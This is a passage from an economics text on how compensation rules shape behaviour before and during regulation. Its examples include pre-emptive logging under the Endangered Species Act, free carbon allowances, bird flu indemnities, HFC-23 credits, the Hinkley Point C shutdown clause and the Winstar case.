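Owners who expect no compensation may hurry too, as in Innes's example of an owner who fells his trees before anyone finds an endangered species on his land. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to harm a protected animal, and officials defined "harm" to include serious damage to its habitat. A landowner therefore could not freely cut down pines where protected woodpeckers lived, but a neighbour could still legally cut equally suitable pines that had no woodpeckers. Miceli and Segerson report that by 1999 no published court decision had found a taking under the Act, so owners had little hope of compensation.

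*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tests whether landowners responded by cutting timber early. It examines the red-cockaded woodpecker in North Carolina, which usually nests in pines more than 70 years old but sometimes uses trees as young as 40. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. At mid-1990s prices, providing 200 acres for one colony cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales.

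In their model, the owner decides whether to cut before any woodpeckers arrive. He should do so if

*g* × *d* × (*B* − *A*) > *C*,

where *g* is the chance that woodpeckers move in, *d* is the chance that officials then find them, *B* is the value of the land if he can log it at the best time, *A* is its value under the restrictions, and *C* is the cost of logging too soon. Even restricted land has some value, because the owner can sell pine needles as garden mulch or let people hunt quail.

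Suppose the restrictions would cost the owner $100,000 and have a 10 percent chance of applying. His expected loss from waiting is $10,000, so he should log now if logging early costs him less than that. If the government promised to pay him $100,000 when the restrictions applied, he would have no reason to hurry. If it promised half that amount, he would still give up as much as $5,000 to log early.

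Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots, first visited in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners had harvested 385 of the plots, when the trees were about 48 years old on average. To measure the risk of restrictions, they counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may fly as far as 15 miles to find a new home. They compared plots that had many colonies nearby with plots that had few, allowing for the age and species of the trees, the productivity of the site, the type of owner and, in some versions, the value of the timber.

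The table gives their estimates of the chance that an owner harvested a plot during the period, using the 15-mile count. The right-hand column uses 171 colonies, the average for plots in the Sandhills, where the woodpeckers were most common.

| Age of the trees | No colonies within 15 miles | 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

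For 50-year-old trees, having many woodpeckers nearby raised the chance of harvest by 6.8 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Owners in areas with many woodpecker colonies also harvested about three years earlier on average than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners harvested much earlier while most didn't change their plans. If one owner in ten cut trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. Ben Cone, a landowner who became famous for his dispute with federal officials, began cutting his trees at 40 years instead of 80.

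Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting removed 4,125 to 13,318 acres of possible habitat in the Sandhills during the period, about 2 to 6 percent of the private pine forest there that was old enough for the birds. In ideal conditions, this land could have supported 21 to 67 colonies. In the early 1980s, only 84 of the region's colonies were on private land.

The statistical evidence is moderately strong. The estimates for colonies within 10 and 15 miles are significant at the usual 5 percent level, but only narrowly and in a test for an effect in one direction. The estimate for colonies within 5 miles is not significant. Lueck and Michael think this may be partly because some of the closest plots were already restricted, so their owners could not harvest them.

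The comparison also depends heavily on the Sandhills, where colonies were far more common than elsewhere. If owners there cut earlier for some other reason, such as better access to sawmills, their earlier cutting could look like fear of the woodpecker. Lueck and Michael used the same timber prices for the whole region because they lacked data on transport costs.

Other studies found similar effects. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber and, when they did, to clear the whole stand. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that the Act sped up land development by about a year. They also found that land marked as habitat lost value when officials published the habitat map, so buyers apparently took the threat of regulation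 seriously.

Advance notice of a rule can cause what the rule is meant to prevent. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that owners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, rushed to clear their pines when federal officials told residents they were mapping woodpecker habitat. Lueck and Michael give a larger example from 1999, when the state proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands and landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. The landowners who dug ditches in North Carolina expected no compensation, whereas the people who built sheds in Shanghai hoped to be paid, but both groups acted in the time between the news and the rule.

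The Act also stopped owners from cutting trees where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell whether this saved more habitat than early cutting destroyed. In *The Cost of Species Protection*, Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues (2025) found that the Act may have reduced the value of only an extremely small number of plots, although they did not rule out large effects in a few tightly regulated markets.

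### Assurance without payment

The government later reduced the threat to owners without offering to pay them. In 1992, federal officials drafted new guidance that roughly halved the land an owner had to protect for each colony. In 1995, they introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements. News From The States explains that an owner who joins must maintain a baseline number of woodpeckers, set after a property survey. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice so that officials can try to move the birds.

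In later work, Lueck and Michael found that the threat of restrictions had led to earlier cutting in the 1980s but found little evidence of this in the 1990s, as one would expect if owners had been reacting to the threat of heavy losses. The change does not show which reform mattered more, because both came within a few years of each other. They also examined national forests in the Pacific Northwest, whose managers do not lose their own money when a rule stops them from cutting. Protecting the northern spotted owl reduced logging there.

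The restrictions may now largely disappear. UC Davis' *How Redefining One Word Strips the Endangered Species Act's Ability to Protect* (2026) describes a federal rule change, announced on July 10, 2026, under which "harm" no longer covers habitat destruction. Owners would then have less reason to cut trees early, but they would be freer to cut them at any time.

Refusing compensation is most likely to speed up a harmful activity if the owner can do most of the harm, and collect most of the profit, before the ban takes effect. A forest owner who fears a ban can fell the trees and sell the timber within a season. Lueck and Michael note that this costs him little if he cares only about timber, since southern pine is most profitable to cut at only 30 to 35 years. A foundry owner cannot collect thirty years of profit in a few months. He may run the furnaces harder before a ban, but the prospect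 of losing the later years' profit mainly discourages him from building the foundry at all.

### Free emission allowances for new coal plants

A rule passed after an owner has felled a forest cannot restore it, but the government can limit a power plant's emissions at any time during the plant's life. A power company therefore gains by building ahead of a new rule only if it expects the rule to be more lenient toward existing plants than new ones, or to compensate their owners.

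Emissions trading can provide such a payment. The government limits total emissions of carbon dioxide and issues allowances, each of which permits the holder to emit one tonne. Dirty plants become more expensive to run if firms have to buy the allowances, but allowances that the government gives out free are a valuable asset. The price of electricity usually rises in either case, because a plant that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. A firm that received its allowances free can therefore make a windfall profit.

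In the early years of the European Union's emissions trading system, Germany gave free allowances to new plants as well as old ones, and gave more to plants that burned dirtier fuel. Suppose a new coal plant would emit 4 million tonnes a year and a gas plant producing the same amount of electricity would emit 2 million. At €20 per tonne, the coal plant would spend €80 million a year on allowances and the gas plant €40 million. The gas plant loses this €40 million advantage if each plant receives all the allowances it needs for free, but keeps it if both receive only enough for a gas plant, because the coal plant must then buy another 2 million.

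Pahle, Fan and Schill (2011), in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments*, estimated how much these rules favoured coal, using a numerical model that combined the German allocation rules with the country's mix of power plants. When the trading system began, the windfall profits a firm could expect from free allowances covered more than half the capital cost of a new hard coal plant. Giving out free allowances for fewer years would not have been enough to make gas more attractive, because coal had other cost advantages. Selling all the allowances, or giving every plant the same allocation based on the cleanest available technology, would have made gas the main choice.

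Zoettl, an economist at the University of Munich, likewise concludes that, in general, free allowances distort investment if they depend on which facilities a firm has installed. The German rules resembled full compensation for the cost of a climate policy. But they applied to plants whose builders already knew about the policy, so nobody could justify the payments as protection for people the law had taken by surprise.

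The model by Pahle and colleagues measures the size of the incentive, but it does not prove that any particular company built a plant because of it. Germany was adding many coal plants at the time, and they describe windfall profits as a widely accepted reason, among several, for this growth. Their result is still useful because it separates the effect of the allowances from coal's other advantages, which a count of new plants could not do.

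### The dispute over TXU

In 2006, the Texas power company TXU planned to build 11 coal-fired units at a cost of about $10 billion. Wald, reporting in the New York Times, called it the country's largest coal construction campaign, with more than 9,000 megawatts of new capacity. The United States had no national limit on carbon dioxide, but many in the industry expected one. Critics suspected that TXU wanted the units running before a limit arrived so that they would be exempt or qualify for free emission allowances.

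The critics had a precedent in the 1990s, when the federal government limited sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave existing plants free allowances in proportion to their past emissions. If Congress did the same for carbon dioxide, the owners of new coal plants could receive allowances on top of their income from electricity. The Environmental Defense Fund's *TXU's Got All the Wrong Answers on Global Warming* (2006) put the extra emissions from the 11 units at 78 million tons a year. At $10 per ton, free allowances for all of those emissions would have been worth $780 million a year.

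However, the sulphur dioxide programme based its allowances on the fuel that plants had burned between 1985 and 1987, and Congress didn't pass the law until 1990, so a company could not get more allowances by burning more coal in 1989. This base period worked like a backdated cut-off date. Under a similar law for carbon, TXU's new units would have earned allowances only if Congress had chosen a base period after they opened, or had set allowances aside for new plants as Germany did.

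The most important document in the dispute is written advice from TXU's own consultants. The Wall Street Journal's *As Emission Restrictions Loom, TXU Bets Big on Coal* reported that, in late 2004, they advised the company not to try to cut carbon dioxide in anticipation of federal action, warning that "early actions" could reduce the allowances it received later. TXU had therefore been told, well before it announced the plan, that higher emissions might bring it more allowances. But the reported advice concerned emissions from TXU's existing business. It did not recommend building new plants, and it does not establish why TXU decided to build them.

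Jim Marston, the Environmental Defense Fund's regional director, went further. He claimed in a press release, without giving a source, that TXU had openly said it wanted to raise its emissions before a federal cap to receive more allowances. Mike McCall, the executive in charge of the construction plan, told Wald that there was "not some game theory here around carbon". He argued that building extra plants to beat a new rule was impractical because nobody wanted plants that would stand idle.

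TXU had ordinary commercial reasons to build. Natural gas prices had tripled in a few years, Texas relied heavily on gas for its electricity, and the industry expected demand in the state to grow by 25 percent over the next decade. The Wall Street Journal reported that TXU's chief executive expected the new plants to add at least $1 billion to annual profits, and that the company said building them together would make each one cheaper. A TXU spokesman told The NewStandard that the company originally planned two units and added the other nine in the spring of 2006. A rush to beat a carbon limit could explain that increase, but so could high gas prices and the savings from building the plants together.

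McCall also thought Congress was unlikely to pass a limit soon, because 40 senators could block one. If TXU's managers believed this, free allowances can hardly have been their main reason for spending $10 billion. The public record supports only the weaker claim that they could have seen the allowances as a bonus if Congress did pass a limit.

Congress never enacted a national cap on carbon dioxide, so TXU's plan never tested how Congress would treat plants that opened just before one. Private equity firms also cut the plan from 11 new coal units to three when they bought TXU in 2007 in a deal worth $45 billion, as World Nuclear News' *TXU going green in $45 billion deal* reported.

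### Speed and cost of the response

Owners seem to respond most strongly when compensation rises with what they build and they can build quickly and cheaply. A villager in Pudong could put up a shed within a week, had a good chance of knowing whether the land would be cleared, and risked little if he was wrong about the terms. A coal unit costs up to $1 billion and takes years to build, so a power company has to predict what a future legislature will do, and will normally want the plant to make money from electricity as well. In Germany, the allocation rules were already law when investors made their decisions, so they did not have to guess. In Texas, companies could only hope for a law, and the evidence that this hope influenced anyone is correspondingly weak.

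## Paying for emergency destruction: infected flocks and waste gases

Landowners often have months to react to news of a new road or a coming ban, but bird flu moves much faster. The government wants to destroy an infected flock before the virus reaches the next farm, and it often depends on the farmer to report sick birds. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore pays for the flocks it destroys. A carbon market created under a climate treaty also paid chemical plants to destroy a waste gas. Farmers and plant managers could both affect how much there was to destroy, but the payments gave them very different incentives.

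### What the government pays for

Highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu, spreads fast and is often fatal to poultry. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) pays owners for live birds it has to destroy, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. When officials find the virus on a farm, they count the living birds and multiply the number by a standard value for that type of bird. An owner who thinks the value is too low can appeal with an independent appraisal. APHIS also covers approved costs of killing and disposing of the birds and pays flat rates for cleaning the barns. Its list of covered costs does not include income the farm loses while the barns are empty.

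Once a flock is infected, its birds are worth little because most would soon die anyway. By paying for them, the government gets an earlier report. Suppose a farm has 100,000 laying hens, APHIS pays $16.94 for each live hen, and 5,000 hens die every day. Each day the farmer waits costs him almost $85,000 in compensation. If he expected no payment, he would have less reason to report the disease and might sell what he could before anyone noticed. When APHIS published its values for 2026, it said that clear and predictable payments supported early reporting.

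### Prevention and reporting as separate choices

The same payment also gives the farmer less reason to prevent an outbreak. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2009) treats the two decisions separately. Before an outbreak, the government does not know how much care farmers take, which creates moral hazard. Once an outbreak starts, farmers also know more than the government about whether their animals are infected, a problem economists call adverse selection.

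Gramig and colleagues ask how to design payments that lead farmers both to invest in prevention and to report infection. They compare the best possible outcome with the best a government can achieve without knowing what the farmers know, and show a trade-off between sharing farmers' risk and keeping their decisions efficient.

A single payment may not achieve both aims. Suppose an outbreak costs a farmer $1.2 million, of which $1 million is the value of the flock and $200,000 is lost income. Precautions costing $50,000 would cut the chance of an outbreak from 20 to 10 percent. If he receives no payment and cannot hide an infection, the precautions save him $120,000 on average, so he takes them. If the government pays the full value of the flock, an outbreak costs him only $200,000. The precautions then save him $20,000 on average, so he skips them.

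In general, a farmer who would report an infection takes precautions if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*L* − *I*) > *c*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an outbreak without and with the precautions, *L* is the total loss from an outbreak, *I* is the payment, and *c* is the cost of the precautions. With these numbers, the payment has to be below $700,000.

The farmer reports an infection only if the payment exceeds what he could make by hiding it and selling the birds. If he could make $300,000 that way, any payment between $300,000 and $700,000 leads him to take precautions and report. If he could make $800,000, no payment achieves both. He reports if the payment is above $800,000, but he skips the precautions. If the payment is lower, he hides the infection and still skips the precautions, because selling the birds would cover so much of his loss that precautions aren't worth their cost.

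The government then needs a second incentive, such as a fine. A 50% chance of a $400,000 fine would reduce the value of hiding the infection to $600,000, so a payment of $650,000 would again achieve both aims.

Alternatively, the government could pay the full $1 million, but only to farmers whose precautions have passed an inspection. A careful farmer would then lose $70,000 on average, counting the cost of his precautions and his lost income. A careless farmer would get no payment, so he would hide any infection and lose $80,000 on average, which gives him a reason to be careful. The drawback is that a farmer who has failed the inspection gains nothing by reporting an infection. Incident reporting by AI firms could have the same problem.

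Farmers probably gain less from hiding bird flu than from hiding a slower disease, because they have little time to sell infected birds before the birds die. If so, the government can get farmers to report infections without paying them the full value of the flock.

### Audits that every farm passed

During the 2014–15 outbreak, APHIS at first paid farms in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan (a plan for keeping disease out). The outbreak cost nearly $1 billion, including $200 million in payments for birds and eggs. APHIS concluded that poor biosecurity had let the virus into some commercial farms. From 2016, it paid larger farms only if they stated that they had been following a biosecurity plan. From 2018, it also required an audit of the plan at least every two years.

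These audits checked documents, and no farm failed them, according to *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), the Federal Register notice in which APHIS announced a new rule. APHIS investigators had meanwhile found lapses on infected farms that had plans. In the invented example, a careless farmer who is sure to pass the audit loses $40,000 on average, compared with $70,000 for a careful one, so the audit gives him no reason to change.

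An outbreak that began in 2022 had cost the government more than $1.4 billion by November 2024, including $1.25 billion in payments to producers. APHIS reported in the Federal Register that 67 commercial farms had been infected at least twice, 19 of them three or more times, and that these farms had received about $227 million for their birds and eggs. In its press release about the same rule, APHIS (2024) instead reported 18 farms with three or more infections and over $365 million in payments to reinfected farms, out of nearly $1.1 billion. The reinfected farms therefore received between about a fifth and a third of the money. Both totals appear to include payments for the first infection, so the repeat infections alone cost less.

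Some recipients were large companies. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *As bird flu payments pass $1B and egg prices keep climbing* (2024) reported that the egg producer Forsman Farms had received eight payments totalling $73 million.

Repeated payments do not prove that farmers became careless because they expected to be paid. A farm with millions of birds will receive a large sum each time, and a farm near infected wild birds may catch the virus twice despite good precautions. APHIS described a producer who had avoided the required audits and had six infected farms in one area, all with serious lapses. Carelessness preceded infection on these farms, but the owner might have been just as careless without expecting to be paid.

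### The rule of December 2024

APHIS wrote that its new rule would make producers less likely to "disregard biosecurity" in the expectation that the government would cover their losses. A commercial farm that has had the virus must now pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks, or APHIS will not pay for the new birds if they become infected. The farm must then pass a video audit every six months until its state declares itself free of the disease. A farm in the "buffer zone", usually 3 to 10 kilometres from an infected farm, must pass an audit before bringing in birds it wants covered.

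On farms closer to an infected one, APHIS won't pay for birds the farmer has brought in if they become infected within 14 days after officials lift the local controls. This exclusion resembles a cut-off date because it denies compensation for a risk the farmer took after officials had identified the danger.

APHIS did not count infections it had detected before publishing the rule. It also exempted smaller farms, such as those with fewer than 75,000 laying hens. But more than 97 percent of turkeys and 99 percent of chickens raised for meat live on farms above the limits.

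The evidence for the audits was encouraging but weak. None of the previously infected farms that volunteered for audits caught the virus again within 180 days of passing and restocking. In buffer zones, fewer than 3 percent of audited farms caught it within 180 days of the audit. But owners who volunteer are probably more careful than others, and APHIS acknowledged that its data were limited. It forecast that the rule would save federal and state agencies between $40 million and $89 million and cost producers less than $1 million.

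### Changes since the rule

APHIS later reopened the rule for public comment and promised to publish any changes. As of 5 June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations section *Highly pathogenic avian influenza; conditions for payment* still contains the audit procedures and lists no later amendment.

The payments became more generous. In February 2025, USDA (2025) announced a plan worth up to $1 billion to fight bird flu and lower egg prices, including $500 million for biosecurity and $400 million for affected farmers. The next day, it raised the payment for a laying hen to $16.94. USDA describes this as a 2.41-fold increase, which implies an earlier rate of about $7.

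A larger payment weakens the incentive to prevent infection if the value of a healthy flock stays the same. But egg prices tend to rise during outbreaks, which makes a healthy hen more valuable too. Farmers who avoid the virus can sell eggs at those higher prices, so they have a reason to take care whatever the payment rules are.

USDA also offered to cover up to 75 percent of the cost of the most urgent biosecurity improvements. In the invented example, a 75 percent subsidy would reduce the farmer's cost from $50,000 to $12,500. He would then take the precautions even if the government paid the full value of his flock, because they would still save him $20,000 on average. Tonsor and Schulz (2018), in a presentation on farm biosecurity, cite research in which Wang and Hennessy found it generally better to subsidise prevention than the destruction of infected animals.

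Birds were lost at a faster rate after the rule than before it. Antognoli (2026), in *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update*, counted 212 million affected birds and 1,005 affected commercial flocks between February 2022 and April 2026. The Minnesota Star Tribune had put the number of birds at 128 million at the end of 2024, so about 84 million were lost in the next 15 months.

We can't tell from these totals whether the outbreak would have been worse without the audits. According to APHIS's *Defend the Flock* (2026), about 75 percent of detections are consistent with infection from wildlife, and the rest with spread between farms. Farmers can clean up spilled grain that attracts birds, but they can't control how many infected ducks fly over. A better test of the rule would compare reinfection rates on farms just large enough to need an audit with rates on similar farms just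 too small to need one.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market set up by the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by burning this gas instead of releasing it. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their climate targets. One tonne of HFC-23 has the warming effect of 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory earned thousands of credits for each tonne it burned.

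The credits were worth far more than the cost of burning the gas. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* put their value at about $140,000 per tonne of HFC-23, 70 times the cost of incineration, which implies that incineration cost about $2,000 per tonne. According to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, which draws on a 2006 New York Times report, an incinerator planned for a plant in Quzhou, China, would cost $5 million and earn about $500 million in credits. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), also critical of the scheme, estimated that the profit from the credits could be five times the profit from selling the refrigerant.

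Suppose a plant spends $2,000 to make a tonne of refrigerant that it can sell for only $1,500. Without credits, it loses $500 per tonne and should stop production. If each tonne also produces 30 kilograms of HFC-23, burning this gas earns $4,140 in credits after incineration costs. The plant now makes a profit of $3,640 per tonne, and would still make $2,140 if it gave the refrigerant away. It also gains from running its process less cleanly, since every extra 10 kilograms of HFC-23 earns another $1,380.

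### How the plants responded

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from registered projects to test whether the emission cuts were real. He found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. This suggests that they were able to produce less of the gas but had little reason to while it earned them money.

The rules limited how much refrigerant production could earn credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that several plants produced exactly the eligible amount each year, although their output had been lower or more variable before they could earn credits (EIA 2010). Ordinary demand for refrigerant would be unlikely to match a regulatory limit year after year. The limits were apparently high enough that some plants increased production to reach them.

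In a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported a similar response in Russia. They studied plants that earned credits under a related Kyoto scheme for destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another industrial greenhouse gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more. Because this evidence comes from a different country and scheme, a peculiarity of the first programme cannot explain both results.

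The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the crediting method. But Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that a United Nations panel confirmed major loopholes, and that the market's board suspended the method in 2010. *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, a reply to Schneider's article, accepted his evidence that the safeguards had failed. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for what a plant would have emitted without the scheme. If regulators set the benchmark at the waste rate of a well-run plant, a manager would earn nothing by letting waste rise above it.

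The extra HFC-23 did no direct harm as long as the plants burned it, but buyers could use the resulting credits to emit more carbon dioxide, even though the plants had produced the gas only to destroy it. The extra refrigerant was also harmful if it leaked, since HCFC-22 is a strong greenhouse gas. But burning gas above the limit earned no credits, so it reduced emissions overall if the plants would otherwise have released that gas. The overall effect on emissions is therefore less certain than the effect on waste production.

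### When a payment makes the hazard profitable

Even with compensation, poultry farmers usually lose money when their birds are infected. An egg producers' trade group says that indemnity payments keep many farms in business but don't cover all the losses from an outbreak (Koons, 2025, *USDA strengthens biosecurity requirements for bird flu related indemnity payments*). A farmer in this position may neglect precautions, but he has no reason to want an infection.

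The table uses the same invented farm, where precautions cost $50,000 and halve the chance of an outbreak. It assumes that the farmer cannot hide an infection.

| Payment for the flock | Farmer's gain or loss from an outbreak | Average saving from precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$1,200,000 | $120,000 |
| $650,000 | −$550,000 | $55,000 |
| $1,000,000 | −$200,000 | $20,000 |
| $1,300,000 | +$100,000 | −$10,000 |

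If the payment is $1 million, a subsidy or an effective audit can still get the farmer to take precautions. At $1.3 million, he would refuse them even if they were free, because an outbreak would make him richer. HFC-23 credits likewise made it profitable for the chemical plants to produce more waste gas, and plant managers had much more control over their waste than a farmer has over a virus.

Payments to farmers could reach this level by accident, because the standard values are averages. A farmer whose hens are near the end of their laying life may receive more than the birds are worth. Owners of unusually valuable flocks can appeal for more money, but overpaid farmers have no reason to appeal. Lost income will usually outweigh the overpayment, unless the farmer had planned to empty the barns anyway.

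Auditing the incinerators would not have solved the problem at the chemical plants, because a manager could safely burn every kilogram of HFC-23 while making as much of it as possible. Paying only the cost of incineration, about $2,000 per tonne, would have removed the profit from producing extra gas. Giving the plants a reason to produce less would have required a charge on the waste or a limit on how much they made.

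## Contracts and treaties that promised payment in advance

The payments to poultry farmers and chemical plants came from general rules, which officials could rewrite once they saw how people responded. A company about to spend billions on a single project may want a firmer commitment, such as a contract or treaty that obliges the government to pay if it later changes the law.

### The shutdown clause at Hinkley Point C

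In 2016, the French power company EDF and China General Nuclear, a Chinese state company, agreed to build the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in south-west England at an expected cost of £18 billion. The British government guaranteed the price of its electricity for 35 years, but the companies would receive nothing until the plant was running. A later government opposed to nuclear power could therefore close the plant after they had spent the money and before they had earned any back.

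The UK government's *Secretary of State Investor Agreement* (2016) promises compensation to investors in a power plant if a future government decides that it doesn't want the electricity. Alex Chisholm, the most senior official in the energy department, explained in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) that the government agreed to this because private companies were financing the plant as well as building it.

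The National Audit Office's *Hinkley Point C* (2017) reports that a shutdown could cost the government up to £22 billion in 2012 prices, more than the expected cost of construction. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* adds that this figure excludes some operating costs after a shutdown. The answer also describes the liability as "almost entirely within the control of HMG" (the British government). That control is incomplete because the promise also covers a political shutdown by a European Union or international authority, even if Britain opposed it.

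### Political closures and safety closures

The clause applies if a public authority permanently prevents the plant from being finished or from running, or refuses to let it restart, because ministers changed the law or policy or instructed a regulator to act. A temporary suspension does not count. If an independent regulator closes the plant on its own initiative, the government owes nothing. The regulator counts as independent unless ministers "procured or encouraged" its decision. The agreement also covers some new legal requirements that the plant cannot meet, or that would cost more to meet than the compensation for closing it.

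Closure for reasons of health, safety, security or the environment is excluded from compensation only if it meets two conditions. First, the danger must directly or necessarily affect Hinkley Point C, including its site, operator or management. A general concern about nuclear power counts only to the extent that it applies there. Second, the closure must be "objectively justifiable by reference to an identified change in the circumstances".

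If engineers found a dangerous fault in a French reactor of the same design as Hinkley Point C, the British government could probably close Hinkley without paying compensation, because the parties agreed that faults at similar plants may be considered. The government would probably have to pay if an accident in a different kind of reactor merely turned voters against nuclear power, or if ministers became less willing to accept a risk that everyone knew about in 2016.

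The government also owes nothing for a justified closure that results from the operator's negligence or breach of its duties, or for a closure connected with the European Union's approval of the state aid.

The safety exclusion resembles Miceli and Segerson's rule of paying only for unjustified closures, and it is similarly hard to apply when the evidence is incomplete. Ministers who ordered a closure because they suspected a serious fault but couldn't yet prove it would risk a bill of up to £22 billion, so they might leave the decision to the regulator.

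### How the payment is calculated

If the government closes the plant before either reactor has started, the investors receive

expected operating income − remaining construction costs − outstanding debt.

The lenders receive a separate payment for their scheduled principal, interest and fees, up to a limit on the total debt. The agreement converts future income and costs into present values using a discount rate based on the project's expected return. At a rate of 10 percent, for example, £110 due in a year is worth £100 today.

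This formula gives investors more than their money back. A project's rate of return is the discount rate at which the present value of its income equals that of its costs over its whole life. If the project is on budget and the discount rate equals its forecast return, the present value of its future income minus its remaining costs equals what the investors have already spent plus the return they expected on it so far.

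Suppose a plant has no debt and needs £10 billion now and £10 billion in a year, with a forecast return of 10 percent. Just before the second instalment, the future operating income must be worth £21 billion, because the first instalment has grown to £11 billion and the second is £10 billion. If the government closes the plant at that point, the investors receive £21 billion minus the unpaid second instalment, or £11 billion. The table shows what happens if costs rise, in billions of pounds.

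| Position after one year | Spent so far | Still to spend | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On budget | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| First stage cost 3 more than planned | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Second stage will cost 3 more than planned | 10 | 13 | 8 |

The investors can't increase the payment by overspending. They can't increase it by planning a larger plant either, because the formula starts from the income forecast in the original financial model, adjusts it for how well the reactors work, and caps the amount of electricity that counts. The agreement therefore works like the cap on lost revenue in the earlier worked example. The government could write such a cap because it was negotiating over two reactors of a known design.

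If a qualifying closure happens after a reactor has started, the investors receive the dividends that the plant would have paid until the price guarantee ended. EDF expected the plant to run for 60 years, so the promise does not cover roughly the last 25 years. After a qualifying closure, the investors also give up the operating company for £1, so they can't take the compensation and keep the plant.

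Later agreements can use a different formula. In a written answer published by UK Parliament in September 2025, the government estimates its maximum exposure under the discontinuation agreement for Sizewell C, the next British nuclear plant, at the highest value of the "Regulated Asset Base", which is broadly the investment that the regulator allows the company to recover from customers. A payment on that basis is closer to a refund of approved costs than to compensation for lost profit.

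### Did the promise lead to the investment?

The investors went ahead at Hinkley Point C, but the shutdown clause was only one part of the deal. The government had also guaranteed a price of £92.50 per megawatt-hour (in 2012 prices), when electricity was selling for around £45. The National Audit Office put the present value of the expected top-up payments at £30 billion.

EDF nearly refused even these terms. Stephen Lovegrove, who had run the energy department during most of the negotiations, told the Public Accounts Committee that EDF's finance director and another board member had resigned in protest. The decision was so close that any valuable term, including the shutdown clause, could have made the difference. But nobody can tell whether EDF would have built the plant without the clause, or would have accepted a higher electricity price in its place.

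A promise of compensation can be a subsidy even if the government never pays. In a press release on a legal challenge to the deal, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) lists three parts of the state aid that the European Commission had approved: the price guarantee, a guarantee of the project's debt, and the compensation for a political shutdown. The British government has not closed the plant, so no court has had to decide what the safety exclusion means.

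### When the United States broke its promise to savings banks

American courts have had to decide what happens when a government makes a promise to investors and then passes a law that breaks it. In the early 1980s, high interest rates left hundreds of savings banks insolvent, and the government's insurance fund could not afford to repay all their depositors, so regulators encouraged healthier banks to take over failing ones. In 1981, Glendale Federal bought a Florida savings bank whose debts exceeded the value of its assets by $734 million. Glendale's net worth was $277 million, so the combined bank's debts would have exceeded its assets by $457 million.

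The regulators let Glendale record the shortfall as "goodwill", an accounting asset, and count it towards the capital that banks must hold against losses. Glendale could write the goodwill off over 40 years. In 1989, Congress tightened the capital rules and stopped savings banks from counting goodwill this way. Glendale survived by raising new capital. Regulators seized two other savings banks that had made similar deals.

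In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts with all three thrifts and owed them damages. The government had argued that a regulator could not sign away Congress's power to change banking law. The main opinion agreed that Congress had kept this power, but interpreted the contracts as a promise to bear the cost if Congress used it, just as an insurer promises to pay for fire damage without promising to prevent fires. A legislature may therefore be able to commit its successors to paying compensation for changing a law, even if it can't stop them from changing it.

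The government also relied on a rule that excuses it from a contract when a general law, passed for public reasons, happens to prevent it from performing. The main opinion rejected this defence because a substantial effect of the 1989 law was to release the government from its own promises. The defence might have succeeded for a law with a broader purpose that affected the government's contracts only incidentally.

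These contracts had no formula for compensation, unlike the agreement for Hinkley Point C, so the courts spent years working out the damages. A trial court awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999. An appeals court set that award aside, and Glendale won about $381 million in 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law. That sum was based on what the broken promise had cost Glendale, not on the profits it might have made. Another savings bank, California Federal, received $23 million, far less than it had claimed.

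The promise's effect on investment is clearer here than at Hinkley Point C. Without the promise, Glendale would have failed the capital rules as soon as it completed the purchase, so it would have had little reason to buy. The promise also created moral hazard, because a bank that counts goodwill as capital can lend freely while its owners have little money at stake. The government would have faced this problem even if it had never changed the rules.

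### No contract, and a ban the owners could foresee

Two German power companies, RWE and Uniper, had no comparable contract when the Dutch parliament passed a law in 2019 to end the use of coal for electricity by 2030. RWE's shares had fallen in 2015 when payments for closing its German lignite plants came into doubt.

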